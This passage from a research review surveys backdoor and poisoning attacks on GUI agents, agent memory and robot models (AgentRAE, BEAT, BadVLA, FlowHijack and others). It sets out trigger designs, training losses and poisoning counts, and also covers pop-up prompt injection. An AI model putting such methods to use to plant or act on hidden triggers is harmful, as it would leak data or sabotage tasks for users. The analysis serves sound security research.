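The state of a task can serve as a trigger too. AgentGhost, from Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, requires two conditions. The user's goal must contain a certain phrase, and the interaction must have reached a certain state, defined by the agent's earlier steps, its current observation or its progress through the task. If $G$ is 1 when the phrase is present and $S_t$ is 1 when the state occurs at step $t$, the agent's action is

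$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{*} & \text{if } G\,S_t = 1\\ \text{the normal action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker's action $a^*$ is a background tool call, for example one that leaks private data. The agent then continues with the user's task.

Cheng and colleagues first tried two methods from text-only research. AddSent uses a fixed sentence as its trigger, and SynAttack uses a particular sentence structure. The table shows results, in percentages, for OS-Atlas-Base-7B, an open GUI agent, on AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks. The exact scores count an action as correct only if both its type and its parameter are right.

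| Attack | Clean steps, right type | Clean steps, exact | ASR, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 75.8 | – |
| Fixed sentence | 74.6 | 61.1 | 99.8 |
| Sentence structure | 72.5 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| AgentGhost | 96.1 | 76.4 | 100 |
| AgentGhost without its contrastive loss | 95.9 | 74.4 | 99.9 |

The trigger sentence activates the backdoor almost every time, so the text method transfers well if attack success is the only measure. But the method also lowers the clean exact score by nearly 15 points, making the agent noticeably worse at its normal tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to a conflict between learning the attack and learning the task.

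Another possible explanation is timing, since a trigger sentence in the goal stays there for the whole task, while the attack should happen at only one step. If the clean score includes the ordinary steps of triggered tasks, a model that can't tell when to attack will lose points on them. The losses also varied by action type. The share of actions with the right type fell from 97.1% to 74.0% for clicks and from 98.3% to 72.0% for typing, but only from 99.5% to 99.3% for opening an app. This looks more like the model wrongly taking the attacker's action at some stages of a task than like a general loss of ability.

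AgentGhost also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal vectors for examples with the same trigger and pushes apart those for examples with different triggers. Without this loss (last row), the clean score was still 13 points higher than with the fixed sentence, so the more specific trigger probably explains most of the improvement.

The comparison shows that a trigger designed for single prompts can be a poor fit for a task with many steps. It does not compare text with images, because half of AgentGhost's trigger is text. The version of AgentGhost that depended on the current observation succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, so that condition did not stop the attack from working.

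The combined trigger needs more poisoned data than a simple word does. Cheng and colleagues found that the attack was much weaker at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%, and that its success rate exceeded 90% only at poisoning rates above 5%. The backdoor also reduced performance unevenly on inputs without the trigger. On the version of AndroidControl with high-level instructions, the overall exact score fell only from 61.0% to 59.3%, but the score for scrolling fell from 78.7% to 62.9%.

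### App icons in notifications

*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the app icon in a phone notification as the trigger. Each icon sets off a different action, such as returning to the home screen or declaring the task complete. The operating system controls how notifications look, so an attacker can't optimise the trigger's pixels the way VL-Trojan does. AgentRAE instead changes how the model represents the icons.

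Ordinary poisoning struggles here because two notifications with different icons are nearly the same picture. Suppose the model's vector for a screenshot is the sum of a shared part, from the background and the notification's frame, and an icon part. If the shared part has length 10, each icon part has length 1 and all are at right angles, the cosine between the vectors for two different icons is

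$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.99$$

Ordinary poisoning then trains the model to produce different actions from almost identical vectors, so an update that strengthens the action for one icon also affects the action for the other.

AgentRAE therefore has two phases. The first is contrastive training on triggered screenshots only. For a screenshot $i$ and another, $j$, with the same icon, it minimises

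$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(r_i,r_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(r_i,r_k)/\kappa)}$$

where $r$ is the model's vector for a screenshot and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar vectors. The loss falls when screenshots with the same icon become more alike and those with different icons less alike. If training shrinks the shared part of the vectors to length 1 and stretches the icon parts to 3, the cosine between different icons drops to $1/10$. In the second phase, the model learns which action belongs to which icon, and it now has clearly different vectors to work from. This phase also includes clean examples with harmless notifications, so that a notification alone doesn't predict an attack.

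Luo and colleagues compared the full method with plain patch-style poisoning that uses the icons as patches. They tested SeeClick and three versions of OdysseyAgent, trained on different splits of the GUIOdyssey data. With three icons, the ASRs were as follows, in per cent. A dash means they did not report the second phase alone for that agent.

| Agent | Plain icon poisoning | Second phase only | Both phases |
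|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 72.1 | – | 95.6 |
| OdysseyAgent, App split | 82.4 | 86.0 | 95.9 |
| OdysseyAgent, Task split | 36.6 | 75.7 | 91.9 |
| OdysseyAgent, Random split | 76.3 | 82.1 | 90.2 |

The paper reports 95.6% for SeeClick in its table but 92.5% in its text. The share of correct steps on clean screens fell by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

Contrastive training accounts for 8 to 16 points of the improvement. On the Task split, the changes to the second phase contributed more, raising the attack success rate from 36.6% to 75.7%. The harmless notifications probably caused much of that rise, since they serve the same purpose as the counterexamples in *BackdoorVLM* that made models use both halves of a bimodal trigger.

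Partial separation of the icons lowered the ASR. On the Random split, Luo and colleagues varied the amount of contrastive training and scored the separation, with a maximum of 1. The ASR was 82% with no contrastive training (a score of 0.03), 74% at a score of 0.35, 78% at 0.72 and 90% at 0.98. They suggest that the first phase takes away some of the model's ability from the start, and that only near-complete separation makes up for this. Four training runs on one agent are thin evidence for this explanation, but they do show that more separation isn't always better.

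With up to nine icons, AgentRAE's attack success rate was between 85% and 99.6%. However, the false trigger rate was high. Between 11% and 25% of harmless notifications set off an action, though Luo and colleagues describe false triggers as rare. At 11%, a phone that shows ten harmless notifications has a 69% chance of at least one false trigger, if errors are independent.

Plain poisoning could perform far worse than the two-phase method. On SeeClick, it had an ASR of 92% and a false trigger rate of 88%, so the agent had mostly learned to react to notifications in general. When the icon set grew from three icons to the larger set, plain poisoning's ASR fell from 82% to 20% on the App split but rose from 37% to 80% on the Task split. These erratic changes make the exact advantage of the two-phase method uncertain.

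The backdoor transferred fairly well to other screen sizes. All poisoned screenshots had the same resolution, but the attack success rate was still between 87% and 94% on three other phone resolutions.

Plain icon poisoning requires control of only the training data, but the contrastive phase requires control of the training loss. An attacker who controls only the data would be limited to something closer to the first two columns of the table.

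### Slowing the agent down

A backdoor can also harm the user while the agent still clicks in the right place. In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) made an agent produce long, pointless reasoning before each action when a pop-up appeared. Their main model was the open agent GUI-R1-3B. With the pop-up present, responses became 359% longer on web pages, 257% longer on desktop screens and 178% longer on Android. The delay did not grow in proportion, rising by 67% on web pages.

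The attack first trains the model to write long responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards or penalties for its outputs, to favour length only when the pop-up is present. Both stages were necessary on web pages:

| Training | Tokens with trigger | Tokens without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 830 | 779 |
| Second stage only | 139 | 129 |
| Both stages | 722 | 158 |

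The first stage alone makes the agent slow whether or not the trigger is present, because that stage contains only triggered examples. The second stage alone hardly lengthens the responses, probably because the model rarely writes long ones, so the rewards have few long responses to reinforce.

Li and colleagues say the attacked agent largely keeps its accuracy, but this holds less well for web pages than for desktop and Android screens. On web pages, the attacked agent was right 63.1% of the time without the pop-up and 49.3% with it, compared with 67.5% for the original agent. On desktop and Android screens, its accuracy with and without the pop-up differed by only about two points.

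SlowBA worked about equally well whichever part of the model was trained. Training the language model made responses on web pages grow by 359%, compared with 335% for the projector and 353% for the vision encoder. In VisualTrap, the backdoor clearly worked better in the vision part. This may be because SlowBA's pop-up is larger and easier to recognise than VisualTrap's patch of noise, and SlowBA's model doesn't have to locate it.

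### Pop-ups and notifications that attack a clean agent

Prompt injection through pop-ups and notifications can also mislead an agent that has no backdoor. The attacker needs no access to training, but the agent has to read the message and follow it. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be an icon or a patch that means nothing to a clean model.

Luo and colleagues tested two such attacks on their clean agents. One used notifications with instructions to the agent, and the other used alarming messages followed by a command. The average ASR was between 1.4% and 2.5%, compared with at least 90% for AgentRAE with three icons. The attacks succeeded at causing a particular click 2% to 6% of the time, and at sending the agent to the home screen 0.1% of the time or less. Luck could explain much of the click success if the attacks were scored by the rule for ordinary clicks, which accepts any click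 within 14% of the target in screen distance, an area of up to 6% of the screen.

These numbers don't show that clean agents are safe from pop-ups. Luo and colleagues adapted both attacks to phone notifications and assumed that the attacker didn't know the user's task. The original pop-up attack was designed for web and desktop screens, where an attacker has more control over what appears and can refer to the task. The agents were also old and weak, and a model that is better at reading and following instructions might be easier to mislead this way.

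Cheng and colleagues suggest that success rates are generally low because training on GUI tasks makes an agent follow the user's goal, and a competing message has to overcome that training. A backdoor avoids this conflict because the attacker has already trained the agent to act on the trigger.

### When the trigger has left the screen

A notification disappears after a few seconds, but its influence may last longer if the agent keeps a record of what it has seen. In Luo and colleagues' description, an agent chooses its action from the task $T$, the current screen $o_t$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier screens and actions:

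$$a_t = \pi(T, o_t, h_t)$$

A trigger visible at step 3 can still be part of the input at step 4, even if the new screen doesn't contain it.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, measured this kind of persistence in agents that plan, store memories and use tools. Their benchmark covers question answering, programming, web use and driving, with both text-only and multimodal tasks. The framework treats an attack as a change to one component's computation or output, which spreads when later steps reuse that output. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 43.6% of attacks on planning, 60.3% of attacks on tools and 78.0% of attacks on memory.

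Triggers in memory may persist the most because an agent can retrieve the same stored entry many times but may revise or replace a plan. These figures measure how often the trigger remains in later stages, not how often the agent does harm. They also combine text-only and multimodal tasks, so they don't show how long an image trigger persists.

Some of these attacks may not be backdoors by the definition above. An attacker presumably can't retrain a commercial GPT model, and a poisoned memory or tool output can mislead an agent without changing its weights. Feng and colleagues' results are still relevant to GUI agents, because a backdoored agent that copies a trigger into its notes could set off its own backdoor again.

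### Recorded screens and live use

Luo and colleagues tested AgentRAE on recorded tasks. The agent sees a stored screenshot, proposes an action and then receives the next stored screenshot, whatever action it proposed. The attack success rate therefore measures how often the agent proposes the attacker's action, but not whether a series of these actions would work on a real phone, or whether the agent would notice an unexpected screen and go back.

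The agents were also poor at their ordinary work, completing between 0% and 12% of whole tasks before any attack. The agent that was most accurate on individual steps got 74.9% of them right. If its errors were independent, it would complete a 15-step task about 1% of the time, but it actually completed 10% of tasks. Testing against recordings can make agents look worse than they are, because a different but workable route counts as an error. A success rate that starts near zero has little room to fall, so the small drop in completed tasks is weak evidence that users wouldn't notice the backdoor.

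On a live phone, a notification that serves as the trigger can appear and disappear between screenshots. Luo and colleagues say that agents take a screenshot every 2 to 3 seconds and that notifications stay up for 2 to 5 seconds. If a notification lasts 2 seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every 3 seconds, the chance of capturing it is two-thirds. An ASR of 90% on recorded screens, where the trigger is always visible, would then fall to 60%.

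Li and colleagues tested SlowBA on a live website, the Chinese rail-ticket service 12306. The backdoored agent took 15.5 seconds to buy a ticket with the trigger and 9.0 seconds without it. This shows that the delay can occur outside a recording, but one ticket purchase is too little evidence to tell how reliably it occurs.

The agents in these attacks use small open VLMs, from Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) to Qwen2.5-VL (2025). Current commercial computer-use systems are much more capable and go through more training. A more capable agent might notice that an action doesn't fit the task, but it could also carry out a longer attack plan that the tested agents would have failed to complete.

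## How do backdoors work in robots and other embodied agents?

A tap on a phone screen is a single action, but a robot arm makes dozens or hundreds of small movements to put a can in a basket. The number of movements a backdoor has to control depends on what the model outputs. In some robots, a VLM acts as a planner. It uses the camera image to write the next step in words, such as "pick up the vase", and separate software carries it out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movements directly. For a common type of robot arm, each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for the state of the gripper.

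A backdoor in a planner has to change only the steps in the plan, because other software still controls the walking and grasping. According to *StepTrigger* (2026), which concerns legged robots, a compromised planner can choose unsafe waypoints or cause collisions. A backdoor in a VLA has to change the movements themselves. Almost any large error will make the robot fail, but making it carry out a different task requires getting the whole series of movements right.

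*TMT* (2026) shows three attacks on the same simulated task, in which a robot arm should put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. With *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), the arm moves away from both cans and achieves nothing. With GoBA, it picks up a box labelled toxic and carries that instead. With *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), it approaches the right object, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task. All three attacks have an attack success rate (ASR), but *BadVLA*'s measures how often the arm fails its task, while GoBA's measures how often it completes the attacker's task. An ASR of 50% for an attack like GoBA may be harder to achieve than 95% for one like *BadVLA*.

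### Why an object is harder to learn than a word

A trigger word enters the model as the same vector every time. The image tokens for an object change with its distance, its angle, the light and whatever stands in front of it. Distance alone makes a large difference. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans about

$$p = \frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ depends on the camera. For a picture 336 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, $f$ is 168. A vase 10 centimetres wide then spans 34 pixels from half a metre away, but only 6 pixels from three metres. In a model that cuts pictures into 14-pixel squares, the vase shrinks from more than two squares across to less than half of one.

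Every poisoned example with a trigger word strengthens the same association, whereas each example with a trigger object shows only one view of it, and the model has to generalise to the rest. If it has too few examples, it may fail to recognise the object from an unfamiliar side. It may also learn an easier clue that tends to appear with the object, such as the type of room or the stage of the task, and then misbehave when the object is absent.

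Earlier attacks with physical objects avoided much of this difficulty. BadVLMDriver (Ni and colleagues, 2024), an attack on driving models, used a red balloon as its trigger. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the balloon's appearance varied little and set off only a single wrong output. A household robot may see its trigger from any side, and it has to keep following the attacker's plan for many steps afterwards.

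### Teaching a planner when to attack

BEAT attacks VLM planners in two simulated household benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the target behaviour is to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, which the agent should pick up and drop on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. If $\hat t$ is the first step at which the object is in view, the backdoored agent should follow

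$$\pi_t = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{benign}} & t < \hat t\\ \pi_{\text{attack}} & t \ge \hat t\end{cases}$$

The agent gets only the current camera image and a text record of its earlier actions and their results. Once the knife is out of view, this record is the only sign that the attack has started.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and malicious demonstrations taught the models to carry out the attack, but not to limit it to scenes containing the trigger object. In InternVL3-8B, the backdoor activated in 81% of the EB-ALFRED test scenarios without the trigger, a vase. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a second training stage that uses pairs of pictures. Both show the same scene at the same point in the same task, but only one contains the trigger object. The model learns to prefer the attacker's action for that picture and the normal action for the other. AgentRAE's contrastive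 training on app icons has a similar purpose.

To see why the pairs help, let $\Delta(v)$ be the amount by which this stage has shifted the model towards the attacker's action and away from the normal one, given picture $v$. For a picture with the object, $v_+$, and its partner without it, $v_-$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(v_+)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(v_-)\big)$$

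where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The first term falls when the model moves towards the attack with the knife in view. The second falls when the model moves away from the attack without it. Suppose the model ignores the knife, so that both shifts are equal. Any gain in one term then costs at least as much in the other, and the loss can't drop below its starting value of $2\log 2$. The room, the task and the history are the same in both pictures, so only a response to the object can reduce the loss further.

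These are the results before and after the second stage, in per cent. The last column gives the success rate on normal tasks in scenes without the trigger.

| Model and trigger | ASR | False trigger rate | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 47.6 → 77.9 | 7.0 → 0 | 10 → 18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 40.2 → 59.2 | 22.5 → 0 | 17 → 34 |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 46.5 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 0 | 11 → 23 |
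| InternVL3-8B, vase | 69.0 → 80.8 | 81.3 → 0 | 16 → 26 |

The full attack did not make the agents worse at normal tasks than models fine-tuned only on normal demonstrations, but those models were already weak, completing only 17% to 32% of the tasks.

The abstract also reports a gain of up to 39% in "backdoor activation accuracy" under limited backdoor data. This figure is a difference in F1, a score that penalises both missed and false activations. For InternVL3 with the knife, F1 rose 39 points, from 0.562 to 0.951. That result comes from the main experiment, which used one malicious training step for every two normal ones. The clearest evidence about scarce data comes from a separate test on Qwen2-VL, which used one malicious step for every ten normal ones. In that test, the second stage multiplied the ASR by more than five.

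Recognising the trigger and completing the attack were separate skills. When Zhan and colleagues skipped the ordinary fine-tuning and used only the pairs, Qwen2-VL detected the knife almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.985. But its ASR was only 58% to 68%, and it completed just 3% to 4% of normal tasks. Similarly, rewording the agent's standing instructions left activation as accurate as before but lowered the ASR from 78% to 66%.

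The knife was also easier to see than a real one would be, because VAB-OmniGibson draws labelled boxes around relevant objects in the camera picture. EB-ALFRED has no boxes, and F1 scores there were lower, at 0.72 and 0.87. Most failed attacks on EB-ALFRED never started, often because the vase was small or partly hidden. With the knife, attacks could also fail after they started, when the agent couldn't find its way or grasp the object.

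Zhan and colleagues then put knives in places where they never appeared in the training data, including bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. The backdoor activated 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks in five scenes. That is the rate of activation, not of completed attacks, and the test covered unusual places more than unusual views of the knife.

Each false trigger rate of zero comes from 100 scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The rates also don't measure how often the trigger would appear by chance. A knife fails the NIST test of rarity, because a robot in an ordinary kitchen would see one every day.

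GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, received only ordinary fine-tuning because OpenAI's service did not offer preference learning with images. The attack failed completely at first, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. After further fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 32% with the knife and 56% with the vase, with false trigger rates of 10% and 20%.

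### Making a robot fail

BadVLA takes a different approach, because it never teaches the robot a wrong movement. Zhou and colleagues split the training into a stage that learns the trigger and a stage that learns the task. The first stage changes the part of the model that processes the input, by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_i \big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i \big\|f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2$$

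Here $x_i$ is a clean input, $x_i'$ is the same input with the trigger, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The first term keeps the model's vectors for clean inputs where they were, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes the vectors for triggered inputs away from the clean ones. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only.

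The part that produces movements therefore never receives the displaced vectors during training, and its output for them is unpredictable. Before the first stage, the vectors for clean and triggered inputs were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, which fell to 0.21 afterwards. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues plot, the arm starts normally and then drifts off course until it misses the object. This is a training-level attack because the attacker chooses the loss.

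They tested the attack on OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, in LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. Three of LIBERO's task sets vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and a fourth, LIBERO-10, mixes these. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of the tasks. With a trigger, they completed none in ten of the twelve tests and 5% in the other two. The mean ASRs were 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick.

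BadVLA calculates the ASR in an unusual way. It multiplies the relative loss of success with the trigger by the share of normal success that remains without it:

$$\text{ASR} = \Big(1-\frac{s_{\text{trig}}}{\hat s_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{\hat s_{\text{clean}}}$$

The $s$ values are the backdoored model's success rates, and the values with hats are the original model's. The result cannot exceed 100%. With a pixel block as the trigger on LIBERO-10, the success rate without the trigger fell from 96.7% to 95.0%, and the success rate with the trigger fell to zero. This gives $1 \times 95.0/96.7$, or 98.2%.

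This formula matters for the comparison with ordinary poisoning. Zhou and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on a mixture of clean demonstrations and triggered ones with random movements. The robot then completed no tasks, with or without the trigger, so the reported ASR of 0% does not show that the model failed to learn the trigger. If ASR were a simple failure rate, it would have been 100%. A second baseline, which trained the model to move as far from the correct action as possible when the trigger was present, had the same result.

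Random movements are a poor target behaviour because they give the model nothing consistent to learn. But the clean demonstrations should have preserved some ability, so the training set-up may also have contributed to the complete collapse. These two baselines don't show that VLAs resist ordinary poisoning, and later results on the same model contradict that idea.

### Making a robot carry out a chosen task

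*AttackVLA* poisoned the training data of three VLAs (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast) with several attacks. It tested them all on LIBERO with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The benchmark's own data-poisoning attack, BackdoorVLA, makes the arm carry out a complete sequence of movements that the attacker chose in advance. Its trigger combines a popcorn container in the scene with a word in the instruction.

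The table shows mean ASRs in per cent. TabVLA is the original name of DropVLA.

| Attack and trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, pixel patch | Task not completed | 100 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| BadVLA, red mug | Task not completed | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| TabVLA, red dot | Arm stays inactive | 97.0 | 73.8 | 94.0 |
| TabVLA, word | Arm stays inactive | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
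| BackdoorVLA, object and word | Arm performs the chosen sequence | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

(*AttackVLA* gives 43% for BackdoorVLA on π0-fast in its introduction, but its overall average of 58.4% fits only the 48.2% in the table.)

BackdoorVLA has the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) and the most demanding goal. A robot that attempts the attacker's sequence but drops the object counts as a failed attack for BackdoorVLA, but would count as a success for BadVLA. Failures unrelated to the attack also raise BadVLA's score. In the BackdoorVLA experiments, SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of LIBERO-10 tasks without a trigger. Counting incomplete tasks as successful attacks would give a model like that an ASR of around 80% even without a backdoor. *AttackVLA* acknowledges this problem and calls for better measures.

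BackdoorVLA's success depended heavily on the task. Its mean ASR across the three models was 82% on tasks with varied objects and 75% on those with varied layouts, but only 28% on LIBERO-10. *AttackVLA* attributes the low figure to the diversity of the LIBERO-10 tasks and the small number of demonstrations for each. In a smaller test on OpenVLA, the shape of the object hardly mattered. Attacks using a cup, a wine bottle or the popcorn container all succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. That test used the tasks on which BackdoorVLA works best, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

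Adding the object to the word lowered the average ASR on all three models, though the combination still did better than the object alone. *AttackVLA* suggests that the two parts interfere with each other during training, but the results for single sets of tasks vary widely in both directions. With π0-fast, for example, the combination's ASR was 6 points higher than the word's on tasks with varied layouts and 32 points lower on tasks with varied objects. Some of the apparent interference could be chance. *AttackVLA* also appears to have trained a separate model for each type of trigger, so we don't know whether the model trained on the combination needed the object at all.

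Controlling a whole sequence of movements becomes harder when the attacker can alter fewer demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) aims for this control with a poisoning rate of 1%. It first optimises the texture, position and size of a three-dimensional trigger object while leaving the robot model unchanged. VL-Trojan similarly fitted flat patterns to a frozen encoder.

### An upside-down cup as the trigger

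The mere presence of a cup is a poor trigger in a kitchen, but an upside-down cup is less common. *FlowHijack* uses such object states as triggers, along with background details such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch. Its target is π0, a VLA that produces movements by flow matching. This method starts from random numbers $A_0$ and gradually turns them into a short series of movements by following a learned velocity $v_\theta$:

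$$\frac{dA_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(A_\tau, o, \tau), \qquad 0\le\tau\le 1$$

Here $o$ is everything the robot observes and $\tau$ measures progress from noise to finished movements. FlowHijack trains the model to start in a wrong direction when the trigger is present. Another loss term keeps the size of the velocity close to normal so the arm doesn't move suspiciously fast. One version of the attack drives the arm to a fixed pose, and another adds a small, constant error that makes the gripper narrowly miss its object.

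Small errors matter because VLAs often produce several movements at once. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) explains that the robot carries out such a chunk without looking again, so errors in the individual steps add up. If each of ten steps is off by 2 millimetres in the same direction, the hand ends up 2 centimetres off target, enough to miss a thin handle.

*FlowHijack* compared the small-error version with an adaptation of BadVLA. The ASR here is the percentage of tasks that failed with the trigger present.

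| Trigger and attack | LIBERO-10 | Varied goals | Varied objects | Varied layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, BadVLA | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| White patch, FlowHijack | 86.7 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| Object state, BadVLA | 62.2 | 11.2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| Object state, FlowHijack | 64.4 | 100 | 73.1 | 91.1 |

BadVLA did better with the patch, but with an object state it nearly stopped working on two of the four sets of tasks. *FlowHijack* attributes this to a good vision model giving similar vectors to an upright and an inverted cup, while BadVLA tries to force those vectors apart. This doesn't explain why the two attacks were so close on the other two sets. The adaptation also left out the term in BadVLA's loss that keeps the vectors for clean inputs in place, so the original method might have done better.

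On LIBERO-10, ordinary failures account for part of both attacks' scores. With the object state as the trigger, the BadVLA model failed 25% of these tasks when the trigger was absent, and the FlowHijack model failed 17%. The triggers therefore added about 37 and 47 percentage points, respectively.

The backdoor responded to the cup's orientation, not just its presence. In the tasks with varied goals, nearly every attempt failed with an inverted cup, while about 10% failed with a cup that was upright or on its side. Only 2% failed without a cup, so a cup in those other positions may also occasionally trigger the backdoor. The ASR stayed at 95% or more when the inverted cup was in two other places, and when it was half or double its usual size. Shrinking the cup to 1% of its usual size lowered the ASR to 21%.

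### Do robot models pay less attention to words?

*FlowHijack* avoids text triggers on the grounds that VLAs are "vision-dominant", meaning they respond more to visual input than to subtle changes in the instruction. *BackdoorVLM* reported the opposite, text dominance, for VLMs. *FlowHijack*'s evidence is two small tests on an unpoisoned π0. In one, adding "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer did not change what the arm did. In the other, the arm still put the bowl on the plate after the word "bowl" was removed from the instruction "put the bowl on the plate".

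Both tests show that a clean model can ignore a small change in wording, but not that poisoned training would fail to make it react to a word. A clean model ignores a trigger before that training, whether the trigger is a word or a patch. BadVLA's patch, for example, left the model's vectors almost unchanged before the attack. When *AttackVLA* trained models on poisoned data, words worked better than objects for BackdoorVLA, even on π0-fast, a close relative of π0 that produces movements as tokens. On that model, the word had an ASR of 55% and the object 42%. *TrapVLA* (2026) also uses text triggers, which cause preselected kinds of failure in VLAs.

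Vision dominance therefore seems to describe how some clean robot models use their instructions, but it seems to be a poor guide to which triggers they can learn. *FlowHijack* gives a stronger practical reason to prefer visual triggers. An attacker usually can't add a word to someone else's instruction without the user noticing, but may be able to leave an object in the room.

### Tests on real robots

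BEAT and BadVLA ran only in simulation, where the lighting is controlled and the software tracks the position of every object. *FlowHijack* and *AttackVLA* also used a physical Franka arm, a robot common in research laboratories.

*FlowHijack* defined ten tasks on a desk and a kitchen counter. In one, the robot arm picked up an ink bottle normally, but when a white bag was in the background, the gripper drifted and missed the bottle. In another, the gripper closed on empty air beside a bowl when a cup had its lid on. The paper says the backdoored models failed consistently when the trigger was present, but it gives no success rates for the physical trials.

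*AttackVLA* does give figures, from 200 trials with π0-fast. TabVLA, triggered by a blue cube, made the real arm release its object in only 20% of trials, while the visual trigger had an ASR of 94% in simulation. The simulated trigger was a red dot inserted into the camera picture, so the drop reflects both the move to a real arm and the change from a drawn mark to a physical object.

BackdoorVLA held up better. Its trigger combined the same kind of blue cube with a word in the instruction. One backdoored model was trained to drop a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and another to put it on a plate. On average, they did so in 50% of trials with the trigger, and completed 60% of their normal tasks without it. The closeness of these rates suggests that clumsy handling caused many of the failed attacks. *AttackVLA* did not test the cube and the word separately on the real arm. Since the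 word was the stronger trigger in simulation, the cube may have contributed little to the 50% success rate.

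## Do these attacks scale to larger models, more data and later training?

Researchers usually plant a multimodal backdoor in a model with fewer than ten billion parameters, using a few thousand training examples, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) immediately afterwards. Commercial developers train larger models on far more data, and often continue training after the stage an attacker could have poisoned. Whether an attack still works under those conditions depends on how many poisoned examples it needs as the amount of clean data grows, and on how much of the backdoor later training removes.

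### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A poisoning rate is a share of the training data, so an attacker needs more poisoned examples to reach the same rate in a larger dataset. At a 1% rate, *BackdoorVLM* used about 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones, and *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* used 50 alongside 5,000. The same rate in a collection of a billion examples would require ten million. If backdoors needed a fixed share of the data, the largest training sets would be almost impossible to poison.

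The best evidence from text suggests that these attacks need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each model's standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

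With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it did not work reliably at any. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. (Souly and colleagues measured success by how improbable the model's output became after the trigger, and not by an ASR. They treat a rise of 50 in perplexity, the usual score for this, as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.)

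They found the same pattern with two less trivial behaviours. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, the ASR still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why clean data might matter so little, and when it might matter more. Suppose each poisoned example adds one unit to the strength of the backdoor, and each clean example wears away a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of whatever strength has built up. If $N$ poisoned examples are scattered evenly among $M$ clean ones, the final strength is about

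$$S = N\,\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon M}}{\varepsilon M}$$

When $\varepsilon M$ is much smaller than 1, $S$ is close to $N$, and only the number of poisoned examples matters. When $\varepsilon M$ is much larger than 1, $S$ is close to $N/(\varepsilon M)$, so their share of the training data matters. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on clean text does little to weaken the model's response to it, and $\varepsilon$ is probably tiny. But a large enough training set could still make the share matter.

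In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, such as producing gibberish, which requires no planning or knowledge of the situation. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions in particular contexts, and they say such behaviours might need more data. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in this first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for those larger models is an extrapolation.

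### Poisoned pictures among millions

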